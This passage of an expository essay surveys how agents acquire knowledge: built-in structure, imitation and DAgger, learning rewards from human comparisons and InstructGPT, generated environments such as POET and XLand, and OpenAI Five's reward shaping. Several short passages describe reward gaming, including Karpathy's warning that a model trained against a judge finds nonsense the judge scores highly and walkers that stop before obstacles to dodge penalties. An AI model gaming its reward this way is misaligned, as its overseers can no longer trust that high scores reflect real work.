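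Marcus's wider argument doesn't depend on the count. DeepMind had removed built-in parts one by one and found that two-player games with no chance and no hidden information needed little built-in structure. Marcus objects that this shows little about other kinds of tasks. The board game Diplomacy, for example, requires players to form coalitions and work out what other players intend. He proposes ten candidates for building in, including objects, causality, paths and obstacles, and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. He concedes that the case for building these in is weaker, because nobody had searched systematically for built-in knowledge that helps across many tasks.

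### Forms that structure can take

**Convolution** is the most successful example so far. A layer that connects every point of a Go board to every point of its output needs $361 \times 361 = 130{,}321$ weights. A convolutional layer can instead apply one three-by-three filter, with nine weights, everywhere on the board. Once the filter learns to detect a pattern in one corner, it can detect that pattern in the others without further training. This design assumes that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears, which is only approximately true in Go because the edge of the board matters.

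**Graph networks** apply the same idea to objects. The network represents each object as a node and each relation between two objects as a link. One small function, shared by all the links, calculates how one object affects another. A second function, shared by all the nodes, adds up these effects and updates each object. A network trained on collisions between three balls can therefore run on ten with no new weights, although its predictions may get worse. The scene must first be divided into objects, which is easy in a simulator and harder with a camera. Lake and colleagues describe a version of DQN that received a list of objects and treated reaching each one as a subgoal, which let it make progress on games with sparse rewards such as Montezuma's Revenge.

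With **built-in search**, designers specify how an agent looks ahead, and the agent learns what to expect when it does. AlphaZero and MuZero both work this way.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of convolutional networks, proposed building an agent from **separate modules**. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how a series of actions would change it. A cost module scores the predicted states, partly with fixed drives that the designers choose and partly with a learned estimate of future costs. An actor module searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The design also includes a short-term memory and a module that adjusts the others to the task. The world model learns mainly by observing and predicting, not from reward, so the agent could use the same model for many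 goals. MuZero's model, by comparison, learned only what helped it predict rewards, results and good moves in one game.

This design builds in a good deal of structure, although LeCun usually argues against doing so. In a 2017 debate he told Marcus that none of the ten candidates needed to be innate. The design is consistent with that answer if designers fix how the modules divide the work and the system learns about objects and causes. As of 2026, LeCun still argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and Marcus still disputes claims that existing systems have general intelligence. As a remedy, LeCun relies on learned world models, while Marcus has long favoured hybrids that combine neural networks with built-in symbolic machinery.

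### Whether structure becomes a limit

Sutton argues against all such proposals, saying that built-in knowledge helps at first but proves "counterproductive" in the long run. The players who walked straight to the princess are a small example, since an assumption that works well in most games kept them from finding anything better in this one. Marcus answers that having less built in isn't a virtue in itself. A young ibex on a cliff is better off with some innate sense of footing than with a flexible brain that has to learn from falls. This argument works well for robots that can break, but it has less force in a simulator, where a fall does no damage.

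In *A Better Lesson*, written a week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) rejects Sutton's reading of the history and argues that human design has moved to other parts of the process. People designed convolution, and for most problems they still choose the network's architecture and training procedure, and collect and label the examples. Brooks describes an image network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in any light. Designers could build in that ability or collect enough labelled pictures to teach it, and Brooks counts both as building in knowledge. He wants any comparison of approaches to count all the resources each one uses, including human work, computation and energy.

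Brooks is right that AlphaZero and the image networks needed a lot of human design, but some designs can be reused more widely than others. A rule about king safety helps a chess program, while convolution has helped with photographs, Go boards and Atari screens. Sutton's argument is much stronger against specialised rules than against widely reusable designs. Brooks also expected rising computing costs and slower progress in chips to make Sutton's approach impractical, but so far they have mostly restricted it to organisations that can afford it.

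A commenter on Brooks's post thought both men were right, and that the difficulty lies in encoding knowledge that rules out wrong solutions but not correct ones. Convolution comes close to doing this for photographs, because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture.

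## The case for learning from people first

Designers can give an agent knowledge without writing it as rules. They can record what people do, train the agent to copy it, and then ask people which of the agent's attempts are better. On this view, most of what an agent knows should come from people's behaviour and judgement, and reward should refine what it can already do.

### How little a final reward teaches

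Andrej Karpathy tried the opposite order, starting with reward, at OpenAI in its early years. In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he describes a project to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Pressing keys at random almost never earned a reward, so the agent had little to learn from. Karpathy now thinks the project came far too early, because "you have to get the language model first," and today's computer-using agents start from one.

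Karpathy also thinks an agent learns very little from a reward at the end of a task, even when it sometimes succeeds. Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem a hundred times and gets the right answer three times. Training then makes every step of those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns. A long attempt yields a single number, which he compares to "sucking supervision through a straw". A person would review the work and decide which parts had gone well.

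The code for the 20-press lock contains 20 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. One demonstration supplies all 20, while a failed attempt rules out only one of 1,048,576 possible codes, which gives about a millionth of a bit. If an agent already succeeds half the time, each result gives a full bit. A final reward is most informative once the agent has a fair chance of success, which is a good reason to learn from people first and from reward second.

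Karpathy compares pretraining on internet text to what evolution does for animals. He calls it a "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work, since nobody knows how to repeat evolution for a machine. Patel objects that evolution supplies a way of learning rather than knowledge. Karpathy answers that pretraining supplies both, because a model that learns to predict text picks up both facts and general skills, such as learning from examples in its prompt. He would like to remove many of the facts, because he thinks models rely on them too much and do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet.

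### Copying and compounding errors

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, in which designers record an expert's observations and actions and train a network to predict the action from the observation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, explain that showing a robot how to grasp an object is often easier than writing a reward for grasping, and that the robot doesn't have to explore. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a similar example, how firmly to hold a wet cup. It also reports that training on recorded human demonstrations has solved tasks on which the competing reinforcement-learning methods failed. Pretraining on text is a similar kind of copying, in which the model learns to predict the next word a person wrote.

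The weakness of cloning is that the agent learns only from situations the expert got into. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so recordings of good driving contain almost no examples of getting back from the verge. A small steering error can take the agent somewhere it has no examples for, where it is more likely to make another.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The agent disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations the expert meets. If $J(\pi)$ is the total cost of the agent's policy and $J(\pi^*)$ that of the expert's, then

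$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The bound has one factor of $T$ because a mistake can happen at any step, and another because each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. With a 1% error rate, the extra cost is at most $10^2 \times 0.01 = 1$ for a 10-step task and $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$ for a 100-step task. No policy's total cost over 100 steps can exceed 100, so the bound allows total failure.

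Some problems reach this bound. Suppose an agent always gets the first step wrong but would copy the expert perfectly in the other 99 situations. Its error rate on the expert's data is only 1%, but if the first mistake takes it somewhere it can't return from, it fails at all 100 steps. If mistakes instead occur at random, with a 1% chance at each step, an agent that never recovers spends an average of about 37 of the 100 steps off course, while one that recovers immediately makes an average of one mistake.

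An agent can learn to recover if someone shows it how. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The agent first learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then acts on its own, and the expert records the right action for each situation the agent reached. The designers add these corrections to the earlier data, retrain the agent on all of it, and repeat. Apart from a constant that doesn't grow with the task, the bound becomes

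$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in situations the agent itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover with an added loss of at most 2, a 1% error rate adds at most 2 over 100 steps and at most 4 over 200. If the expert can't recover from a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again.

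Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off a floating track at any point. A person supplied the steering corrections. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of expert driving because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In Super Mario Bros., the player trained by behaviour cloning often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further back and so never showed how to get free. DAgger fixed this too, although the expert in that game was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. A human expert would have had to label thousands of situations per round, which is the method's main drawback.

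Later theory has given better results for cloning in some settings and worse results in others. Foster and colleagues proved that with cloning alone, the gap between agent and expert can grow linearly with task length if the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the expert's action, instead of a count of mistakes. Their result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the agent uses one policy for every step, and that its network can represent the expert's policy. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, they found that longer tasks didn't widen the gap once they had put rewards on a common scale.

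Robots often choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to turn a joint. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable. Expert data that covers enough situations avoids the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies: committing to several actions at a time and collecting more varied demonstrations. DAgger is still a standard remedy, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026).

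### Learning a reward from comparisons

Copying needs somebody who can do the task. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in the body of a one-legged robot, but most people can say which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method on such judgements. A person can't score every action, because the agent may need thousands of hours of experience. They therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the person's judgements and supply the reward. The method works as follows:

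1. The agent acts, and the software selects pairs of clips from its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches both clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared.
3. The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip. Training adjusts these numbers so that the preferred clips get higher totals.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise the reward model's numbers, and the agent's new behaviour supplies new clips.

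The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into probabilities of preference. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the summed rewards of clips A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

With totals of 3 and 1, this gives $20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7) \approx 0.88$. Totals of 13 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. It is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if the person picks B, so a surprising choice changes the reward model much more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction here from 0.88 to 0.84.

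In tests of the method, the agent learned only from comparisons, without access to the true reward. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the agent outperformed the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score. People had given it credit for any progress towards passing another car, which an agent driving at random rarely manages. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so the individual scores are uncertain.

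The backflip is a better example of the method's usefulness, because it had no existing reward. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the simulated robot had learned to flip, land upright and repeat. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, whereas contractors had made most of the earlier ones. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons of Atari clips would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

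The comparisons have to continue while the agent trains. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, the reward model had no examples of the agent's later behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

### InstructGPT and the divergence penalty

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained using both demonstrations and comparisons. OpenAI started with GPT-3, which was pretrained to continue internet text and often failed to follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine of the models' answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs,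 and a reward model learned from these pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model's score as the reward.

The reward model had learned from answers written by models close to the starting one. Its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away, and a policy that pushes them too high can end up with worse answers. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

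$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\pi_0$ is the model that had learned only from the contractors' answers. If training makes an answer ten times as likely as it was under $\pi_0$, the penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ is $0.1 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.23. Training favours the change only if the reward model scores that answer far enough above the alternatives to outweigh the penalty. The logarithm of the ratio of $\pi$ to $\pi_0$, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Researchers still use this penalty; *SWE-Critix* (2026), for example, applies it to a model that learns to judge whether a coding agent's work will pass its tests.

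Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. In 85% of comparisons, they preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Contractors who had not contributed to the training data had similar preferences. When answers were supposed to use only the supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

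This is strong evidence that a modest amount of human judgement can change how a pretrained model uses its abilities, but weaker evidence that the judgement added new ones. Performance on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation fell, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last stage. The paper astonished Karpathy because a short period of training on text that looked like conversation turned an autocomplete system into an assistant that kept what it had learned in pretraining.

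The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted their choices with about 72% accuracy. More training couldn't have improved the predictions much, because the contractors disagreed about which answer was better. Ouyang and colleagues also say that their method trains the model to match the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

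### Where human feedback is used now

Developers have since added other sources of reward. For mathematics and programming, they often use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result against a known answer or a set of tests. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on the language model of that name, describes rewards from a mixture of programmed rules, a reward model trained on people's preferences, and judgements by other models.

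*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) shows how developers divide the work of scoring responses. Programs check answers in logic and code, and test whether the model followed instructions. A language model checks answers in science and mathematics, where a correct answer can take many forms. For tasks with no checkable answer, a reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response and estimates how likely it is to be preferred. This reward model was trained on pairs of answers labelled by preference, much as InstructGPT's was. The developers also give zero reward to any response with invented citations.

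Long reports and professional advice are hard to judge as a whole, so developers score them in parts, using a written guide called a rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes a rubric for each question from a reference answer. The rubric marks items as essential (such as a safety check without which the response is worthless), important or optional, and lists common mistakes. Another model then checks a response against each item, and the results are combined into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this extends reward training to open-ended tasks, but makes the training depend heavily on the quality of the judge. Karpathy warns that a model trained for long against such a judge will almost certainly find nonsense that the judge scores highly.

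People can also train the judges. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write the scoring guides and rewards it when its guide ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. *EnGRICH* (2026) starts from a limited number of written human critiques explaining why one answer is better. A model learns what to look for from these critiques, then applies it to a larger set of examples that record only which answer won. In both cases, a small amount of human judgement affects far more rewards than people could assign themselves.

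Developers still use demonstrations. *GLM-5* (2026) reports adding answers written by human experts as examples of style and quality, to avoid relying only on answers from models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding. Each specialist first imitates high-quality examples and then trains on reward. A single model then learns from the specialists' corrections to its own outputs. This step resembles DAgger, with models in place of the human expert.

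### Whether human data sets a ceiling

The main objection to this approach is that an agent that copies people can't become better than they are. Imitation learning theory measures success by how close the agent comes to the expert, and Foster and colleagues point out that the expert needn't be any good. Silver and Sutton similarly object that language models learn from text that contains only what people already know.

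Comparisons raise this ceiling, because people can recognise behaviour they can't produce. The backflipping robot did something no human teacher could have demonstrated. But comparisons fail when people can't tell which of two answers is better, or when they prefer the worse one, as in Silver and Sutton's recipe example.

Reward training after imitation can take a model beyond the methods it copied, because a program can check a result regardless of how it was reached. Karpathy says a model trained this way can "discover solutions that a human might never come up with". The clearest precedent is AlphaGo, which started from human moves and later beat Lee Sedol. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, also began with human games.

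AlphaGo Zero's later success showed that human data was unnecessary for Go. This doesn't prove that the human moves had held AlphaGo back, because DeepMind had changed other parts of the program too. Self-play also provides a steady supply of wins, which an agent pressing keys at random on a web page lacks. For such tasks, human data may be the only practical way to reach the first success.

The weight $\beta$ on the divergence penalty partly determines how far an agent can move beyond its human starting point. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to what it learned from people, including their mistakes. Lowering it lets the policy find better answers, but also worse ones that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Developers can safely lower $\beta$ further when a program checks the result, provided the program checks for what they want.

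## The case for putting the effort into environments

Some researchers think the environment, which includes any program that checks the agent's results, matters more than anything else in training. In their view, a general learner picks up whatever its environment requires and little more, so designers should put most of their effort into choosing or generating environments.

### Easy paths and hard paths

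Richard Ngo, who has worked as a researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in 2020 for putting the effort into environments. Following Sutton, he assumed that future agents would have powerful networks with few built-in assumptions, so what they learn would depend mainly on their training environments.

Ngo framed the problem in terms of a loss landscape, where each point is a possible setting of a network's weights and higher points mean worse performance in training. Training moves the network downhill from wherever it starts. He asked two questions about the landscape that an environment produces. The first is how much lower the ground is where the network is generally intelligent than elsewhere. The second is whether the slopes lead there or into hollows where the network has only specialised skills and any small change makes it perform worse.

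The "easy paths hypothesis" is that many environments give general intelligence a large advantage and allow ordinary training to reach it. The "hard paths hypothesis" is that such environments are rare, even among large collections of tasks. Paths can be hard even where a generally intelligent agent would score best, because training may get stuck before finding such an agent.

Ngo's main evidence for hard paths is the history of AI. Researchers expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, but programs mastered each with narrow skills. Training improves a network's score on the task it is trained on, so if specialised tricks are enough to win, training doesn't push the network to develop anything broader. AlphaZero, for example, mastered chess without needing to read. Ngo later told Daniel Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that a system can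 memorise rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but needs something more when environments vary widely or data is scarce.

Human beings became generally intelligent although nobody designed their surroundings for it, but Ngo thinks this is weak evidence that design is unnecessary. Only intelligent beings can ask the question, so they will always find a suitable environment in their past, however rare such environments are. He lists many features that may have helped our ancestors, including large groups, long childhoods, dexterous fingers and vocal ability. He also imagines giving other animals as many neurons as people have, with no added weight or energy use, and letting their brains evolve for a hundred million years. He expects that most species still wouldn't discover scientific laws. Nobody can run this experiment, so it makes hard paths plausible but doesn't show that they are typical.

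One critic replied that researchers already had plenty of environments they couldn't master. Nobody had failed at Go for lack of a simulator, and people struggling to train a single agent on 57 Atari games didn't need another. GPT-3's developers had more text than they used. Karpathy's early web agent fits this objection too, since the web had plenty of tasks for it.

Ngo answered that the fact that some environments are unsolved doesn't show whether better ones would bring much faster progress towards general intelligence. He asked whether researchers with 10,000 times as much computing power, and algorithms from ten years in the future, would know what to train on. If not, environments would become a bottleneck unless somebody worked on them first. He conceded that the case that they were already a bottleneck was much weaker. His answer is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test,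 because the claim depends on environments nobody has built.

### Algorithms that generate their own tasks

A year earlier, Clune (2019) had proposed in *AI-GAs* that algorithms should create the environments. An AI-GA, or AI-generating algorithm, learns as much as possible of what general intelligence requires instead of relying on people to design each part. Clune gives it three "pillars": a search for network architectures, a search for learning algorithms, and the automatic generation of environments, including their rewards. He considers the third the hardest and least studied. His evidence that the approach can work at all is evolution, which he admits took "unfathomable amounts of computation".

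Clune agrees with Sutton that learned systems eventually replace hand-designed ones, but he doesn't think self-play is enough. In Go, the opponent improves but the board and the rules stay the same, so no amount of self-play at Go or Dota will produce an agent that can drive, write poetry or do science.

He also explains why designers can't simply reward an environment generator for producing intelligent agents. Even if they could agree on a measure of intelligence, it would give no guidance early on. If someone tried to breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting for high IQ scores, every bacterium would score zero. Later the measure could mislead, because the steps that lead to an invention often don't resemble it. The microwave oven came out of radar research, and a programme that rewarded engineers for heating food faster probably wouldn't have produced it.

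Clune had already helped to build a small example of such a generator. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trained a simulated two-legged walker on obstacle courses that the algorithm generated during training. The walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. It has solved a course when it reaches the end with a score of at least 230. POET starts with flat ground and one untrained network, and then repeats these steps:

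1. **Mutate.** Once a network scores 200 or more on its course, the algorithm can make altered copies of that course, with slightly wider gaps, higher stumps or rougher ground.
2. **Filter.** It tests the new courses and discards any on which the walker scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Unusual courses get priority. In the main experiment, up to 20 courses are active at a time, and the oldest make way for new ones.
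3. **Train.** Each course has its own network. The algorithm tries 512 slightly altered versions of the network and shifts its weights towards the versions that scored best.
4. **Transfer.** It regularly tests each network on the other courses. A visiting network that does better than the resident replaces it.

In one run, training on a harder course gave a walker a skill that improved its performance on an easier one. The walker had learned to shuffle along on its knees on flat ground. A copy moved to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until it learned to stand up. The algorithm then transferred this copy back to the flat course, where it replaced the kneeling walker and eventually scored 349. The kneeling walker had reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

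Wang and colleagues then trained new networks directly on some of the difficult courses that POET had solved. The best scores were between 14 and 40, because the walkers learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling. A conventional curriculum, which made the course gradually harder until it reached the target, often worked for the easier targets but failed on the harder ones with the same amount of training. Without transfers, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest class.

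These comparisons favour POET somewhat, because the researchers chose the targets from courses it had already solved. Wang and colleagues say the method can't guarantee a solution to a problem chosen in advance. Its variety was also limited to gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground, so it could generate only obstacle courses, however long it ran. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledges that the original had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation.

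### XLand and AdA

DeepMind tried a much larger space of tasks in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021). Software generates the landscape, objects and goals in XLand, a simulated 3D world. Goals combine simple relations such as "near", "on", "holding" and "seeing". In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent, while the opponent's is not to be seen. An agent receives a reward of 1 at every step on which its goal is met, for up to 900 steps.

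Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so the system tests each one before training on it. One possible setting accepts a task only if the agent beats a randomly acting player by at least 2 points in all ten trial runs. Another rejects a task if the agent ever scores above 450. The thresholds also change during training, as the system copies and varies the settings of its most successful agents.

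The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks, none of which it had trained on. The rest were impossible even for people, mostly because they required the agent to make an opponent hold something or stand somewhere. This is an impressive range, but the agent needed only one rewarded step out of 900 to succeed at a task. It also played hide and seek and capture the flag reasonably well without training on either.

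Its failures followed from what the training worlds had left out. Those worlds had no inescapable pits, and in a test with a chasm the agent fell in and stayed there. It could prop up a slab as a ramp but failed when it needed several ramps. It also never worked out that it could lead a player who was following it onto a particular floor, though thirty minutes of extra training taught it an easy version of this task. Across a range of hand-written tasks, such training raised its average score from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum, while a new agent given the same training reached 9%.

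The experiments also show that the choice of tasks mattered. Stooke and colleagues measured the score that the agent exceeded on 90% of test tasks. That score fell by about 65% when they removed task selection, and by about 30% when they replaced the part of the network designed around the logic of the goals. Built-in structure therefore helped too.

Two years later, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained an agent called AdA to work out unfamiliar rules by experiment. They added rules to XLand about what happens when objects meet. A yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple pyramid when they come near each other, and the agent may not know the rule in advance. It gets several trials at the same task and remembers earlier ones. Its weights stay fixed during a test, so any improvement comes from its memory.

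On 30 hand-written tasks, AdA improved from trial to trial about as quickly as human players, though the players complained of delays in the controls. A pool of 25 billion training tasks produced better agents than a pool of 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger network. But AdA failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in training. In early tests, human demonstrations helped on some tasks but couldn't make up for gaps of this kind.

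The agents needed more than the right tasks. An agent that could look back at particular moments in its memory learned to adapt, but one with a plain recurrent network, an older design that compresses the past into one running summary, did not. The largest network also did worse than a much smaller one unless it began by imitating a small trained agent.

### Environments for language-model agents

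In 2025 and 2026, developers of language-model agents took up a similar view. Pretraining text is plentiful, but an agent that manages calendars or repairs software needs somewhere to try things and see what happens. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that environments are taking over the role of datasets. A dataset has a fixed difficulty, so it can be too hard for a weak model and too easy for a strong one, while an environment can adjust as the agent improves. Practising on real systems is expensive, and mistakes may be irreversible. Simulations built by hand take a lot of work and cover few situations. The survey's alternative is to build environments automatically, either by generating them as code or by training a neural network to predict how the world would respond.

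Its authors work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a public research body. Companies that build and host environments have a more direct commercial interest in the claim that environments are scarce. Turing, for example, sells training data and environments to AI developers, so it gains if they decide to spend money on environments. The claim may still be true, but the evidence that more environments bring broader ability is thin. Li and colleagues say that researchers have yet to establish "environment scaling laws", which would show how ability grows with the supply of environments. They also find that methods for checking an environment's correctness are well developed, while those for measuring its diversity and realism are not.

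The open-source project OpenEnv provides a common format for such environments. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes an environment that runs as a server and training software that communicates with it through three commands. "Reset" starts a new attempt, "step" submits an action, and "state" returns the current state. Each step returns an observation, a numerical reward and a signal that shows whether the attempt is over.

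An environment's developer has to decide what goes into each of these. In the word game Wordle, an action is a five-letter guess. The observation shows which letters are right, misplaced or absent, but the target word stays hidden. The attempt ends when the agent finds the word or has used six guesses. A calendar environment uses the same three commands with different actions, observations and scoring. Some environments also offer tools through MCP, a standard way for agents to find and call them. Finally, the developer packages the server with fixed versions of the software it needs, so that others get the same behaviour.

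Small choices in an environment's design can change what an agent has to learn. Turing's Calendar Gym tests whether agents can schedule meetings with limited access to other people's calendars. Turing reported that agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task gave each calendar's exact identifier, but about 40% when it described the calendar in ordinary language. An environment that always supplied the identifier would give an agent no practice at finding the right calendar.

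The reward can also go wrong. In an environment for drawing a pelican, automatic checks gave credit for bicycle-like shapes even when the model hadn't learned to draw the bird. In a painting project, an attempt scored zero whenever the scoring software crashed. Suppose five equally good paintings deserve 0.8 each, but the software crashes while scoring one of them. The group's average falls to 0.64, and a method such as GRPO then wrongly discourages that painting. The developer fixed this by leaving attempts with failed scoring out of the group.

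### What would count against the view

Training in Go, chess or StarCraft, each a narrow environment, clearly did not produce broad ability. If it had, that would have been evidence against the view. The failures of the XLand agent and AdA also fit the view, since both struggled with situations that were absent or very rare in their training.

Language models are harder to reconcile with this view. When GPT-3 showed a wide range of abilities after learning only to predict text, Ngo agreed that the environment mattered less than he had thought. Models have since become much more general, which counts against his suggestion that suitable training might be very hard to find. Their generality is weaker evidence against the broader claim that training content determines ability, because internet text describes a huge variety of situations. Someone who considers text a rich environment can count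 these models as support for the view, but then has less reason to insist on building simulated worlds.

A cleaner test would hold the environment fixed and change the learner. One of Ngo's critics predicted that a better architecture, trained on the same text as GPT-3, would learn to reason where GPT-3 could not. Ngo accepted that some architectures learn more than others from the same data, but maintained that the content of their learning comes from the environment. AdA's memory experiment was a small version of this test. It kept the tasks and total network size the same, and whether the agent adapted at all depended on the architecture.

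## What agents for Dota 2, StarCraft II and Minecraft were given

Teams that built agents for large commercial video games could run few controlled tests like the one on AdA's memory. They usually combined several kinds of help and kept what seemed to work, so none of the four views fully explains their results by itself.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which controlled all five heroes on a team. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps for the agent, so a reward for winning comes very late.

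The designers therefore also rewarded 20 other things. They chose these at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and changed them little afterwards. A win gave every hero on the team 5 points. A hero also gained 0.006 points for each unit of gold it collected and lost 1 point if it died. Destroying one of the enemy's defensive buildings gave every hero between 2.25 and 6 points. Some terms partly offset others. For example, a hero lost 0.6 points for killing an enemy hero, because the gold and experience from the kill already earned it so many points.

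Heroes become far more powerful during a game, so late events would have produced most of the reward. To prevent this, the designers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

$$0.6^{T/10}$$

where $T$ is the number of minutes since the game began. Collecting 1,000 gold was worth 6 points at the start and about 1.3 points after half an hour. The weights went back to their full values at the start of each new game, so the extra rewards did not fade away over the course of training. The designers also subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so that one team's gain was the other's loss.

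A setting called team spirit, $\tau$, controlled how much the heroes shared. If a hero earned $\rho_i$ and the team's average was $\bar\rho$, the hero received

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

Suppose one hero earns 10 points and its four teammates earn nothing. With $\tau = 0$, it keeps all 10. With $\tau = 0.5$, it receives 6 and each teammate receives 1. With $\tau = 1$, everyone receives 2. In small tests, heroes with $\tau = 0$ learned fastest at first, because each hero's reward more clearly reflected its own actions. Heroes that shared part of their reward soon did better, and OpenAI eventually raised $\tau$ to 1.

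OpenAI also simplified the game for OpenAI Five, using only 17 of the 117 heroes and leaving out items that let a player control several units at once. The smaller hero pool may have saved less training than one would expect, since a pool of 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20% in a test of early training.

At each step, the Dota 2 agent received about 16,000 values from the game's data, such as the position and health of every visible unit, instead of the screen image. Drawing the images for every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. The values covered only what a human player could find out, but the agent received them all at once, while a person has to click around the map. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy and carry, which abilities to improve, and where to send the courier that delivers items.

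The agents' designers changed some parts of Dota 2 only for training. Agents learned early to stay away from Roshan, a powerful monster, because it always killed them. The designers gave Roshan random health in each game, so that even weak agents sometimes met one they could beat. They also varied the heroes' starting strength and items, which prepared the agents for a wider range of opponents.

OpenAI Five then learned by playing against itself, with older versions as opponents in a fifth of its games. By early April 2019, its network had received about 7 million updates, each based on 1 to 3 million steps of 0.133 seconds. If the agent used each step about once, as the designers intended, this amounts to 30,000 to 90,000 years of play. Updating the network took about 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ calculations a second for a day. These updates accounted for only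 about 30% of the computing cost, which also included running the games.

That month OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

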